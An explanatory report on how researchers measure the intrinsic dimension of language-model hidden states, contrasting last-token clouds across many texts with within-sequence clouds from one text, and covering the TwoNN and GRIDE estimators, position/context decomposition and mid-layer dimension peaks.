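# Token-level and prompt-level geometry of language-model representations

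## What are the two point clouds, and how is their dimension measured?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Each of its layers computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token, or piece of text. Researchers treat many of these vectors as a point cloud in a space with thousands of dimensions and measure the cloud's shape. The shape is evidence about what the network has learned, such as how many independent features of the text the vectors carry and in which layers those features appear.

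Some researchers build a point cloud by taking one vector from each of many texts, while others take every vector from a single text. Both clouds come from the same network, often from the same layer, but they can lead to opposite answers to the same question.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with a vector from a fixed table. *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as a map from a token's identifying number to a point in the model's vector space. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so at this stage a token has the same vector in every text.

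The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part gathers information from other tokens' vectors, and a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and a token's hidden state is its value after a given layer. Layer 0 is the embedding layer, where the vectors enter.

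Most direct comparisons between the two clouds use OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and, in some studies, OLMo-7B. Each model has 32 layers after the embedding layer, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. These are base models, trained to predict text but not tuned as assistants. They date from 2022 to 2024 and are small compared with the leading systems of late 2026, so measurements on them may not carry over to those systems.

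Attention in these models is causal, which means information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The cat sat on the mat", the hidden state of "sat" depends only on "The cat sat". Only the hidden state of "mat" depends on the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model converts a token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

### Building the clouds

Take five prompts of six words each, and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token.

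| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
| B | She | paid | the | bill | in | cash |
| C | Rain | fell | on | the | old | roof |
| D | He | lost | his | keys | last | night |
| E | Most | birds | can | fly | very | far |

At a given layer, say layer 10, the model computes thirty hidden states, one for each cell. The last-token cloud consists of the five hidden states in the right-hand column, those of "mat", "cash", "roof", "night" and "far". A within-sequence cloud consists of the six hidden states in a single row. For prompt A, these are the hidden states of "The", "cat", "sat", "on", "the" and "mat". Each of the other prompts has its own six-point cloud. The last-token cloud and prompt A's cloud share only one point, the hidden state of "mat".

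A last-token cloud gives one dimension per layer for a whole collection of texts, whereas the within-sequence method gives one per layer for each text. Researchers can compare the dimensions of two prompts only with the within-sequence method, because each prompt is a single point in a last-token cloud.

Real clouds are much larger. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and divided them into batches of 10,000, so each of their last-token clouds has 10,000 points. The sequences could end mid-sentence. The main source for within-sequence clouds is a paper with two versions under different titles. In the first version, *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) took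 2,244 long documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept the first 1,024 tokens of each. This gave them 2,244 clouds of 1,024 points at every layer.

Cheng and colleagues use the last token's hidden state because, they argue, causal attention makes it the only one that holds information about the whole sequence. It is also the only one the model decodes to predict what comes next. This makes it the natural choice for representing a text with a single vector.

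Viswanathan and colleagues wanted to study how the tokens of a text affect one another. They start from mathematical work that describes a transformer as a system of interacting particles, with tokens as the particles. In that description, the change in a token's vector at each layer depends on the vector itself and on the distribution of all the prompt's vectors in space, which mathematicians call the empirical measure. A last-token cloud cannot show this distribution because its vectors, such as those for "mat" and "cash", come from separate runs of the network and never influence each other. The particle description is an idealisation, since under causal attention a token cannot draw on later tokens.

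Three other sets of vectors are easy to confuse with these two.

A pooled token cloud combines tokens from many texts. In the example, it could contain all thirty hidden states or a random dozen of them. It mixes variation within prompts with variation between prompts, which the other clouds keep separate.

A mean-pooled cloud has one point per prompt, like the last-token cloud, but each point is the average of all the prompt's hidden states. The example would give five averages, which generally don't match the hidden state of any actual token. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) built clouds this way for networks trained on proteins and on images, so that they could compare sequences of different lengths. Viswanathan and colleagues mistakenly list that paper among the last-token studies. The mistake may matter, because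 Cheng and colleagues found the layers richest in meaning at the peak of the dimension curve, while Valeriani and colleagues had placed them in the dip that follows. Cheng and colleagues suggest that averaging may partly explain the difference.

The model also has a table of token embeddings, which doesn't depend on the prompt. The word "the" occurs in prompts A, B and C, and the model looks up the same row each time. By layer 10 the three hidden states differ, because the words before "the" differ. Papers sometimes call hidden states "token embeddings" too, so readers have to check which one an author means.

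### A clash of names

The published labels for the two main clouds contradict one another. The January 2025 version of the paper by Viswanathan and colleagues uses "prompt-level" for work on last tokens and "token-level" for its own clouds. Song and colleagues, writing in March 2025, use the terms the same way. The later revision, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, uses "dataset-level" for last-token work and "prompt-level" for its own clouds.

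| Work | Final tokens of many prompts | All tokens of one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, January 2025 | prompt-level | token-level |
| Song and colleagues, March 2025 | prompt-level | token-level |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, later revision | dataset-level | prompt-level |

"Prompt-level intrinsic dimension" can therefore mean either of two quantities, and one paper uses it for a different one in each of its two versions. The rest of this report uses "last-token cloud" and "within-sequence cloud" instead, even when a cited paper uses other terms.

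### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a data cloud is the number of independent features needed to describe its points locally without losing much information. It can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a loose scroll sits in three-dimensional space, but an ant on the paper can move in only two independent directions, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. The hidden states of the models above have 4,096 coordinates each, but the clouds typically have intrinsic dimensions in the tens.

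Researchers can't directly observe the surface on which hidden states lie, so they estimate its dimension from the distances between points. The simplest widely used method is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the second nearest.

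The reasoning goes like this. Draw a ball around a point, just large enough to reach the second neighbour. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. A ball of half the radius has a quarter of the area in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions it has less than a thousandth of the volume. The chance that the nearest neighbour is closer than r₂ by more than a factor μ is therefore μ to the power −d:

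P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

The formula depends only on the dimension, not on how densely the nearby points are packed. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the nearest neighbour, at distance r₁, is almost as far away as the second, at distance r₂, and r₂/r₁ is close to 1.

It follows that the natural logarithm of the ratio has an average of 1/d. To estimate d, take the logarithm of r₂/r₁ at each of the N points, add them up, and divide:

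d = (N − 1) / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

Using N − 1 instead of N in the numerator removes a small upward bias. Suppose the average log ratio in a cloud of 1,024 points is 0.1, so the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first. The sum is then 102.4, and the estimate is 1,023 / 102.4, or about 10 dimensions. If the average is 0.025, the second neighbour is only about 2.5% farther away, the sum is 25.6, and the estimate is about 40. Viswanathan and colleagues report similar values in their revision, giving a typical order of around 10 for within-sequence clouds and around 40 for last-token clouds. Cheng and colleagues describe their last-token results more loosely, as of order ten, compared with a hidden dimension in the thousands.

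Dimensions of 10 and 40 thus differ by a few percent in the relative distances of neighbours, and measuring that difference reliably takes many points. In *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) reduced a test set of 5,000 points to five, the size of the last-token cloud in the example above, and the confidence interval for the dimension ran from 0.69 to 4.37. Their variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 for a cloud of 1,024 points with a true dimension of 10, provided that the method's assumptions hold.

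Facco and colleagues, who introduced TwoNN, computed the dimension by fitting a line rather than by using the formula with N − 1. They sorted the ratios, plotted them so that the theory predicts a straight line through the origin, and took the slope of the fitted line as the dimension. They left out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few stray points can badly distort the fit. On a 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the top tenth. On a Swiss roll, the rolled sheet described earlier, it was 2.01 either way. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) still describes TwoNN by its line fit, while Denti and colleagues derive the formula above by maximum likelihood, which finds the dimension that makes the observed ratios most probable. Papers that report a "TwoNN dimension" may therefore have used different calculations.

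### GRIDE and range scaling

TwoNN estimates dimension using only the immediate surroundings of each point, and noise can hide the structure at that scale. Denti and colleagues demonstrate this with a spiral, whose true dimension is 1 because a single number fixes each position along the curve. When they added random noise to all three coordinates, TwoNN returned 2.99, because the noise spread nearby points in all three dimensions.

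Their remedy is GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator. It replaces the first and second neighbours with any two, the n₁-th and the n₂-th, where n₂ is the larger number. Write μ for the ratio of the two distances. If the points are spread evenly out to the farther neighbour, μ has the probability density

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) · μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) ]

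where B is the beta function, a standard constant once n₁ and n₂ are fixed. No simple formula gives d here. A computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable, and since the likelihood has a single peak, the search is easy. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 the expression shrinks to d/μ^(d+1), the law behind TwoNN, so TwoNN is the special case of GRIDE that uses the closest neighbours.

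The rank of the farther neighbour, n₂, is called the range scaling and is usually set to twice n₁, the rank of the nearer one. At range scaling 2, GRIDE compares the second neighbour with the first; at 64, it compares the sixty-fourth with the thirty-second. A larger range scaling means a wider neighbourhood and a coarser view of the cloud. On the noisy spiral, the estimate fell from 2.70 at range scaling 200 to 1.56 at 500 and 1.00, the correct dimension, at 1,500.

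A larger neighbourhood does not always give a better estimate, because it may take in curves and changes of density that violate the assumption of even spread. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) points out that TwoNN is more likely to meet this assumption because it stops at the second neighbour. When Denti and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow towards the size of the whole dataset, the estimates fell towards 1, even for ten-dimensional cubes. Researchers commonly compute the dimension at many scales and look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues picked a plateau by eye for each combination of model and text collection, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reproduces their set-up.

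The papers also use different terms here. The "scale" k in Cheng and colleagues is the rank of the nearer neighbour, n₁, and is usually about 32, which corresponds to a range scaling of 64 in the terms above. Viswanathan and colleagues mainly used a range scaling of 2 in their first version and 4 in the revision. The best-known measurements of the two clouds therefore differ in neighbourhood size as well as in which points they include.

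Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling the words of their texts lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last-token cloud, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a prompt raised that of the within-sequence cloud.

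## If every token ends some prefix, why do the clouds differ?

These opposite results are puzzling because both clouds contain the same kind of vector. In a causal transformer, every token's hidden state is the last-token vector of the prefix that ends with that token.

### One function, two sets of contexts

At layer 0, the vector at position t depends only on token t and, in models that add a vector for position, on the number t. In layer 1, attention at position t combines the vectors at positions 1 to t, and the feed-forward network uses only the vector at position t, so the new hidden state depends only on tokens 1 to t. Each later layer repeats this step with the vectors from the layer below, so the same is true of its hidden state at position t. Deleting the tokens after position t therefore leaves the hidden state at that position unchanged in every layer.

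So the hidden state of "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat" equals the hidden state of "sat" when the whole prompt is "The cat sat". Choose a layer, and write F for the function that turns a text into its last token's hidden state at that layer. If h(c,t) is the hidden state at position t of text c, then

h(c,t) = F(first t tokens of text c)

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses this property to trace how a representation changes from token to token. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses it to collect data in two runs. The model first generates an answer of up to 512 tokens, and a second run over the prompt and answer together then yields the hidden state for every step of the generation.

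*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) gives a stronger demonstration, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. The algorithm tries candidate tokens for position 1 until one produces the observed hidden state, keeps that token, and moves to position 2. It computes each candidate's hidden state from only that token and the ones already recovered, so it would fail if later tokens affected earlier hidden states.

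Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions on a model's initialization and training, F almost surely sends different texts to different points. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same last-token vector. Each point in either cloud therefore identifies one text, so F erasing information from one cloud can't be why they differ. The theorem doesn't determine the clouds' dimension, though, because a function can keep a million points distinct and still place them all close to a line.

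The difference must come from the texts that researchers feed into F. In the table of five six-word prompts, the last column is the last-token cloud of the full prompts, and each earlier column is the last-token cloud of shorter prefixes. For example, the third column holds the hidden states of "sat", "the", "on", "his" and "can", which are the last-token vectors of "The cat sat", "She paid the", "Rain fell on", "He lost his" and "Most birds can". The contexts in a column all have the same length and are separate draws from a collection of texts. A row instead holds successively longer prefixes of one text ("The", "The cat", "The cat sat" and so on), so each context contains all the shorter ones.

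In the published experiments, the two sets of contexts hardly overlap. Cheng and colleagues built their last-token clouds from thousands of unrelated texts, each exactly 20 tokens long. A within-sequence cloud from Viswanathan and colleagues uses every prefix of one document, from 1 to 1,024 tokens, so 1,004 of its 1,024 points come from contexts longer than 20 tokens.

Viswanathan and colleagues built a last-token cloud from the same 2,244 documents they used for within-sequence clouds. They cut a 20-token excerpt from around position 512 of each document and took the hidden state of its last token. If the model processed each excerpt by itself, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, that hidden state differs from the one for the same token in the full document, because more than 500 tokens of context are missing. The equation above holds only for prefixes that start at the beginning of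 the text.

Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that the two measurements "probe different manifolds", a manifold being a smooth surface of any dimension. The phrase is fair if it isn't taken to mean two separate structures in the network. F is the same in both measurements, but the choice of contexts determines which region the points cover and in how many directions they spread. Similarly, a surveyor's position readings in hilly country lie on a curve if taken along one footpath and spread over a surface if taken at scattered farms, although the hills are the same.

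Context length alone probably doesn't explain the gap between about 40 dimensions for last tokens and about 10 within a sequence. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension at a fixed position across many texts from the Pile, or one column of the table at a time. The dimension rose steadily with position in both models they tested. They used a different estimator, but if GRIDE estimates follow the same trend, last-token clouds of longer texts would have more than 40 dimensions and the gap would widen.

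Hidden states described as "last token" can also form a within-sequence cloud. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) describes its data as final-token hidden states, but it collects one at each step while a model writes a single response of up to 15,000 tokens. These states come from nested prefixes of one text, so they form a row of the table rather than a column.

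None of this applies to bidirectional encoders such as BERT, where every position attends to the whole text. Cutting "on the mat" from the sentence changes BERT's hidden state for "sat". The points in a BERT within-sequence cloud all share one context and differ only in position, so they are not the last-token vectors of shorter texts. Results from encoders, including some of the pooled-token results below, therefore need separate treatment.

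### Position, context and the remainder

Since one cloud is a row and the other a column, it is natural to ask how much of each hidden state depends on the row and how much on the column. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split every hidden state at a given layer into four parts:

h(c,t) = mean + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

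The mean is the average of all hidden states in the table. The positional part, pos(t), is the average of column t minus the mean. The context part, ctx(c), is the average of row c minus the mean. The residual is what remains of each hidden state after subtracting the other three parts. Two-way analysis of variance uses the same arithmetic.

Take a single coordinate of the hidden states, with invented values for two texts and two positions.

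| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 |
| Text B | 5 | 11 |

The overall mean is 5. The columns average 3 and 7, so the positional parts are −2 and 2. The rows average 2 and 8, so the context parts are −3 and 3. For text B at position 2, the mean and the two parts add up to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, but the actual value is 11, so the residual is 1.

Now compare two points in a last-token cloud. If all the texts have length T, the mean and the positional part are the same for both points and cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

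h(c,T) − h(c′,T) = [ctx(c) − ctx(c′)] + [resid(c,T) − resid(c′,T)]

For two points in a within-sequence cloud, the context part cancels instead:

h(c,t) − h(c,t′) = [pos(t) − pos(t′)] + [resid(c,t) − resid(c,t′)]

TwoNN and GRIDE use only the distances between points, so a part that is the same for every point has no effect on the estimate. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* subtracts each response's mean before measuring, which doesn't change a distance-based dimension for the same reason. In a last-token cloud, pos doesn't vary if the texts are the same length, but it does if their lengths differ. Cheng and colleagues avoided this variation by giving every text 20 tokens. In a within-sequence cloud, ctx doesn't vary. In a pooled token cloud, all three parts vary.

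Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to several trained models, using 6,400 text samples. They left out the first token of each sequence because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the measurements. These are their averages across layers for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | How position enters | Rank of positional part | Relative norm of positional part | Similarity of pos and ctx |
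|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vector added at layer 0 | 11.38 | 0.84 | 0.051 |
| BERT | learned vector added at layer 0 | 12.54 | 0.78 | 0.046 |
| BLOOM | distance penalty inside attention | 10.23 | 0.30 | 0.158 |
| Llama 2 | rotation inside attention | 9.38 | 0.14 | 0.190 |

The rank is the number of independent directions needed to span the positional vectors, ignoring small variations that look like noise. It ranged from roughly 8 to 13 across all the models and text collections. The intrinsic dimension is lower. Song and Zhong found that the positional vectors trace a smooth, often spiral curve, and a curve has intrinsic dimension 1 no matter how many directions it bends through.

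The relative norm divides the strength of the strongest direction in the positional vectors by the strength of the strongest direction in the hidden states, after subtracting the overall mean. GPT-2's average of 0.84 means that position dominates its hidden states in a way that it does not dominate Llama 2's, but not that position accounts for 84% of the variation. The ratio also changes steeply across GPT-2's layers. On OpenWebText it is 1.00 at layer 0 and still 0.97 at layer 8, then falls to 0.63 at layer 10 and 0.08 at layer 12, the last.

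A likely reason for the difference is how each model encodes position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream. Llama 2 adds no such vector to the hidden state. It uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Some positional information still reaches the hidden state. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) notes that causal models can learn position without any explicit encoding. GPT-2 and Llama 2 also differ in size (124 million and 7 billion parameters) and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of position encoding.

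The Llama 2 figure is probably the better guide for more recent models. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use rotary encoding. The direct comparisons of the two clouds also include Llama 3 8B.

The context part contains information about the topic. When Song and Zhong drew sequences from four documents, the context vectors formed four clusters, one for each document. The average cosine similarity between GPT-2's context vectors was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). For Llama 2, the averages were 0.43 and 0.17 on OpenWebText. They were 0.60 and 0.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the clusters were much less distinct there.

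This is a more exact version of the explanation by Viswanathan and colleagues, who attribute the higher dimension of last-token clouds to the weak semantic link between the final tokens of unrelated texts. Differences of topic between whole texts are part of ctx, so they spread out the last-token cloud but not the within-sequence cloud.

### A toy dimension count

Suppose the three varying parts are independent and occupy mutually perpendicular sets of directions, so their dimensions add. Let position contribute 1 dimension, since it is a curve, topic 20, and the residual 8. The 20 and the 8 are invented, because Song and Zhong report a rank only for the positional part.

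| Cloud | Position | Topic | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token | 0 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Within-sequence | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Pooled token | 1 | 20 | 8 | 29 |

The same function and hidden states thus produce dimensions of both 28 and 9, and explaining the gap doesn't require a second mechanism in the network. The residual contributes equally to both clouds, so the gap of 19 equals the topical dimension minus the positional dimension.

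The toy case also limits what could explain the shuffling results. A change in the residual alone would move both clouds' dimensions in the same direction, and a change in topic alone would move only the last-token cloud's. To lower the last-token cloud's dimension while raising the within-sequence cloud's, shuffling would have to remove topical dimensions and add a smaller number of residual or positional ones. For instance, removing ten topical dimensions and adding four residual ones would take the last-token cloud from 28 dimensions to 22 and the within-sequence cloud from 9 to 13.

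Real hidden states do not meet the toy's assumptions, and the equation h(c,t) = F(first t tokens of text c) is enough to prove it. Take two texts that both begin with "The". Their hidden states at position 1 are identical, since the prefixes are identical. But one text goes on to discuss cats and the other tax law, so their context parts differ. The residuals at position 1 must then differ by exactly the opposite amount to make the totals equal:

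resid(c,1) − resid(c′,1) = −[ctx(c) − ctx(c′)]

At the start of a text, the residual therefore depends entirely on the context part. This happens because ctx(c) is an average over the whole row, so it includes information from later tokens that early hidden states cannot contain. Dropping the first token, as Song and Zhong did, removes the extreme case, but texts that share their first two or three words have the same problem.

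This kind of dependence changes the count. Suppose that the topic and position together completely determine five of the eight residual dimensions. Those five bend the cloud into extra directions, like the paper scroll in three-dimensional space, but they cannot vary independently, so they do not add to its dimension. The last-token cloud then has 23 dimensions, the within-sequence cloud has 4, and the pooled cloud has 24.

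The residual may also differ in dimension between the two clouds. Song and Zhong found that it isn't negligible and holds information about particular tokens. A document about cats uses a limited set of words, while the final tokens of thousands of unrelated texts can be almost anything. The residual could easily vary in more ways across texts than within one, and part of the gap would then come from the residual rather than from topic.

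Measurements by Lubana and colleagues count against the toy case in two further ways. If dimensions simply added up, every column would have dimension 28 regardless of its position in the text, but they found that the dimension increased steadily with position. They also measured how much of a token's hidden state lies in the span of the hidden states before it. With the previous 500 tokens as context, this share reached 80% of the variance. Some overlap would occur by chance with 500 vectors, so the comparison included a baseline, but such a high share suggests that much of what looks specific to a token is a mixture of material already in the text.

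Some models come closer than others to meeting the requirement that the positional and context parts be perpendicular. Song and Zhong describe the parts as nearly orthogonal, and their average similarity is about 0.05 for GPT-2 and BERT. For Llama 2, it is 0.19 on OpenWebText and 0.32 on WikiText, both above the value of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors.

The decomposition therefore explains why the two clouds can have very different dimensions, and topic is the obvious candidate for the extra dimensions of the last-token cloud. It doesn't predict the specific values of 40 and 10. That would require measuring the intrinsic dimension of each part separately, in the same models and at the same neighbourhood size.

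### What happens when the tokens are pooled

In the toy case, the pooled cloud has the highest dimension of the three, but an estimator may not find all 29 dimensions, depending on how researchers sample the tokens. If they take every token from five long documents, a token's nearest neighbours would probably come from its own document, where ctx is constant, and the estimate would be closer to 9. If they take one token from each of several thousand documents, the neighbours would come from other documents, and the estimate would reflect the topical dimensions.

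In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) chose a sample between these extremes. For most experiments, they ran the model on 7,000 sequences drawn from a dataset, removed duplicate vectors and picked 60,000 of the remaining token vectors at random, about nine per sequence on average. They then found each vector's 128 nearest neighbours in this sample, applied TwoNN to each neighbourhood separately and averaged the 60,000 results to get the mean local dimension. They measured it at the last layer unless stated otherwise.

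They wanted to know whether they could use this number to track training without labelled test data. Their main experiment with a causal model was on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They trained a two-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 197, so that 155 + 88 gives 46. The training set held between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. For this smaller problem they used at most 3,000 tokens and neighbourhoods of 64.

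Every run soon reached almost perfect accuracy on its training sums, and the mean local dimension of the training data rose over the first few thousand steps. The dimension then fell sharply in the runs that went on to generalise. It stayed mostly flat in the runs trained on 10% and 15% of the sums, which did not generalise within the 60,000 steps shown. Ruppik and colleagues describe the fall as predicting grokking, but they also report that it coincided with the start of the rise in validation accuracy. The fall is therefore better supported as a sign that generalisation is starting, detectable from the training data alone, than as an early warning.

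The model processes each sum as four tokens (a number, an operation sign, another number and an equals sign). All sums that begin with 155 share the same hidden state at "155" and the same hidden state at the operation sign after it. With 197 possible numbers, the first two positions therefore supply at most 394 distinct vectors in total. If the training set holds 30% of the sums, the last two positions supply about 11,600 each, or roughly 98% of the pool once duplicates are removed. The pooled cloud is therefore close to two last-token clouds combined, one for three-token texts and one for four-token texts, and the fall in dimension mostly reflects how the network arranges different sums.

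The overfitting result comes from BERT, so that reasoning doesn't apply to it. Ruppik and colleagues trained BERT to sort lines of dialogue into seven emotions. The mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then climbed back to about 8 as training continued. Validation loss rose strongly over the same period, the usual sign of overfitting. The accuracy scores were less clear evidence of it. A score that weights categories by their frequency declined after the second pass, but one that counts all categories equally improved until about the third, because the model was getting better at the rare emotions.

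In another experiment, the mean local dimension was a better guide than the validation loss to when accuracy levelled off. A system that tracks what a user wants over the course of a dialogue reached its lowest validation loss after 7,500 batches, but its accuracy kept improving for much longer. The dimension also kept falling until around 25,000 batches, when both it and the accuracy levelled off.

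Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) lowered the dimension mainly for text of the same kind. After Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on a set of dialogues, the average dimension for new dialogues from that set dropped by 1.19 standard deviations. For Reddit comments and Wikipedia text, the difference was 0.1 or less. The dimension also dropped markedly in GPT-2-medium, a causal model, on the kind of text used for fine-tuning.

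These averages of 7 to 10 can't be used to test the toy count, in which the pooled cloud has the highest dimension, even though they appear to contradict it. They were computed from the last layer of small encoders with a local version of TwoNN. Ruppik and colleagues warn that the absolute value depends on the sampling and the neighbourhood size, and they advise comparing a model only with its own starting value.

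A change in the pooled dimension also doesn't show which kind of variation has changed. If the toy's pooled cloud falls from 29 dimensions to 24, the model may have lost five topical dimensions or five residual ones. Either loss would lower the last-token cloud to 23 dimensions, but only the residual loss would lower the within-sequence cloud, from 9 to 4.

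## What does the last-token cloud reveal?

The argument for using the last token's vector to summarise a text is that it can draw on every earlier token and is used to predict the next one. This argument is strongest at the final layer, where the vector must already contain everything the model uses for that prediction. It is weaker in the middle layers, because information held at earlier tokens can still reach the last position through attention in later layers.

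### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues measured the dimension of last-token clouds for texts from BookCorpus (a collection of novels), the Pile and WikiText-103 in OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. In four models, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between about layers 17 and 23. All five models also had a second rise near the output, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse this second rise.

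The main peak also appears with longer texts and in models of other sizes. Cheng and colleagues got very similar results from OPT and Pythia when they lengthened the Pile texts from 20 tokens to 128. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters also have the peak. It is much higher at 6.9 billion parameters than at 2.8 billion, but only slightly higher at 12 billion than at 6.9 billion. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the peak for 100-word texts in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5.

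The peak develops during training. Untrained models don't have one, and scrambled text greatly reduces it in trained models. Cheng and colleagues measured several copies of Pythia saved during training, from step 512 to the final step, 143,000. The dimension grew in every layer over that period, and the curve became more sharply peaked.

### What the peak layers contain

To find out what the model computes in these layers, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's hidden state. They trained a separate probe with 200 hidden units for each task at each layer, and repeated the training five times.

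| Task | What the probe must decide | Accuracy across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | Drops sharply from about the start of the peak |
| Word Content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Drops after the first few layers, tends to recover after the peak |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | Reaches or nears its maximum within the peak |
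| Odd Man Out | Whether a random word replaces a noun or verb | Reaches or nears its maximum within the peak |
| Coordination Inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | Reaches or nears its maximum within the peak |

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes performed at chance, so the probes' accuracy on the real labels came from information in the hidden states and not from memorising examples. However, the evidence on grammar is thin. It comes only from Bigram Shift, because the other syntactic tasks in the collection gave results that were hard to interpret.

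Two practical tasks gave the same result. Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states to tell positive from negative reviews in a set of 25,000 film reviews, and to detect toxic comments in a set of 30,588 online comments. In all five models, accuracy levelled off within the peak.

Many properties change with depth in a network, so two of them could change at similar layers by coincidence. OPT offers some evidence against this, because its dimension peaks about ten layers later than in the other models and its accuracy on the grammar and meaning tasks also levels off later. But accuracy stays high in all the models as the dimension falls after the peak, so a high dimension isn't needed to hold this information. The peak is better described as the stage where the information first becomes easy to read.

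Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with one another, using a measure called information imbalance. For each text, find its nearest neighbour in cloud A, then look up how that neighbour ranks by distance in cloud B. With N texts,

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

In a set of 10,000 texts, if a text's nearest neighbour in A is on average its 500th nearest in B, the imbalance is 0.1. A value near 0 means A's neighbours predict B's, and a value near 1 means they are unrelated. Because the measure uses only ranks, it works even when the two clouds have different dimensions.

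Where two models' peaks coincided, their imbalance was consistently low, often below 0.1, so different networks placed the same texts next to each other. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest peaks, predicted the other models' neighbours better than those models predicted theirs. Low values also occurred outside the peaks, so two models can agree without a high dimension. The peak layers poorly predicted neighbours in their own model's first layer. This fits the probing results, since the first layer mostly reflects which word comes last.

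### Peak or valley?

Valeriani and colleagues instead found meaning in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. In their protein models, the dimension peaked at about 20 to 32, depending on model size, then fell to a long plateau of 5 to 7. They checked how many of each protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives. The share grew through the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and fell to 0.4 in the last layer. In the image models, neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object about 40% of the way through the network, where the larger models had a dip in dimension. In a preliminary test on Llama 2 70B, which had three peaks and two dips, sentences were most likely to share their neighbours' sentiment at the first dip.

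Valeriani and colleagues used mean-pooled clouds, and averaging removes part of the variation. In the decomposition from the previous section, the averaged point is

average of row c = mean + ctx(c)

Mean-pooling averages out the token-level residual, so a mean-pooled cloud varies only in the prompt-level component, ctx. A last-token cloud also varies in features specific to the final token, including those the model uses to predict the next word. A layer could have many dimensions of this token-specific variation that don't appear in a mean-pooled cloud.

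Averaging is probably not the whole explanation. Valeriani and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it lowered the dimension without changing the basic shape of the curve. The two groups also tested for meaning in different ways, with Valeriani and colleagues checking whether neighbours shared a label and Cheng and colleagues training classifiers.

Suppose a cloud varies equally in 40 independent directions and sentiment is one of them. A classifier can find that direction and ignore the other 39. Nearest neighbours are chosen by distance across all 40, so they would agree on sentiment only slightly more often than chance. If a later layer drops 30 of the other directions, neighbours will agree more often, even though the layer holds no more information about sentiment.

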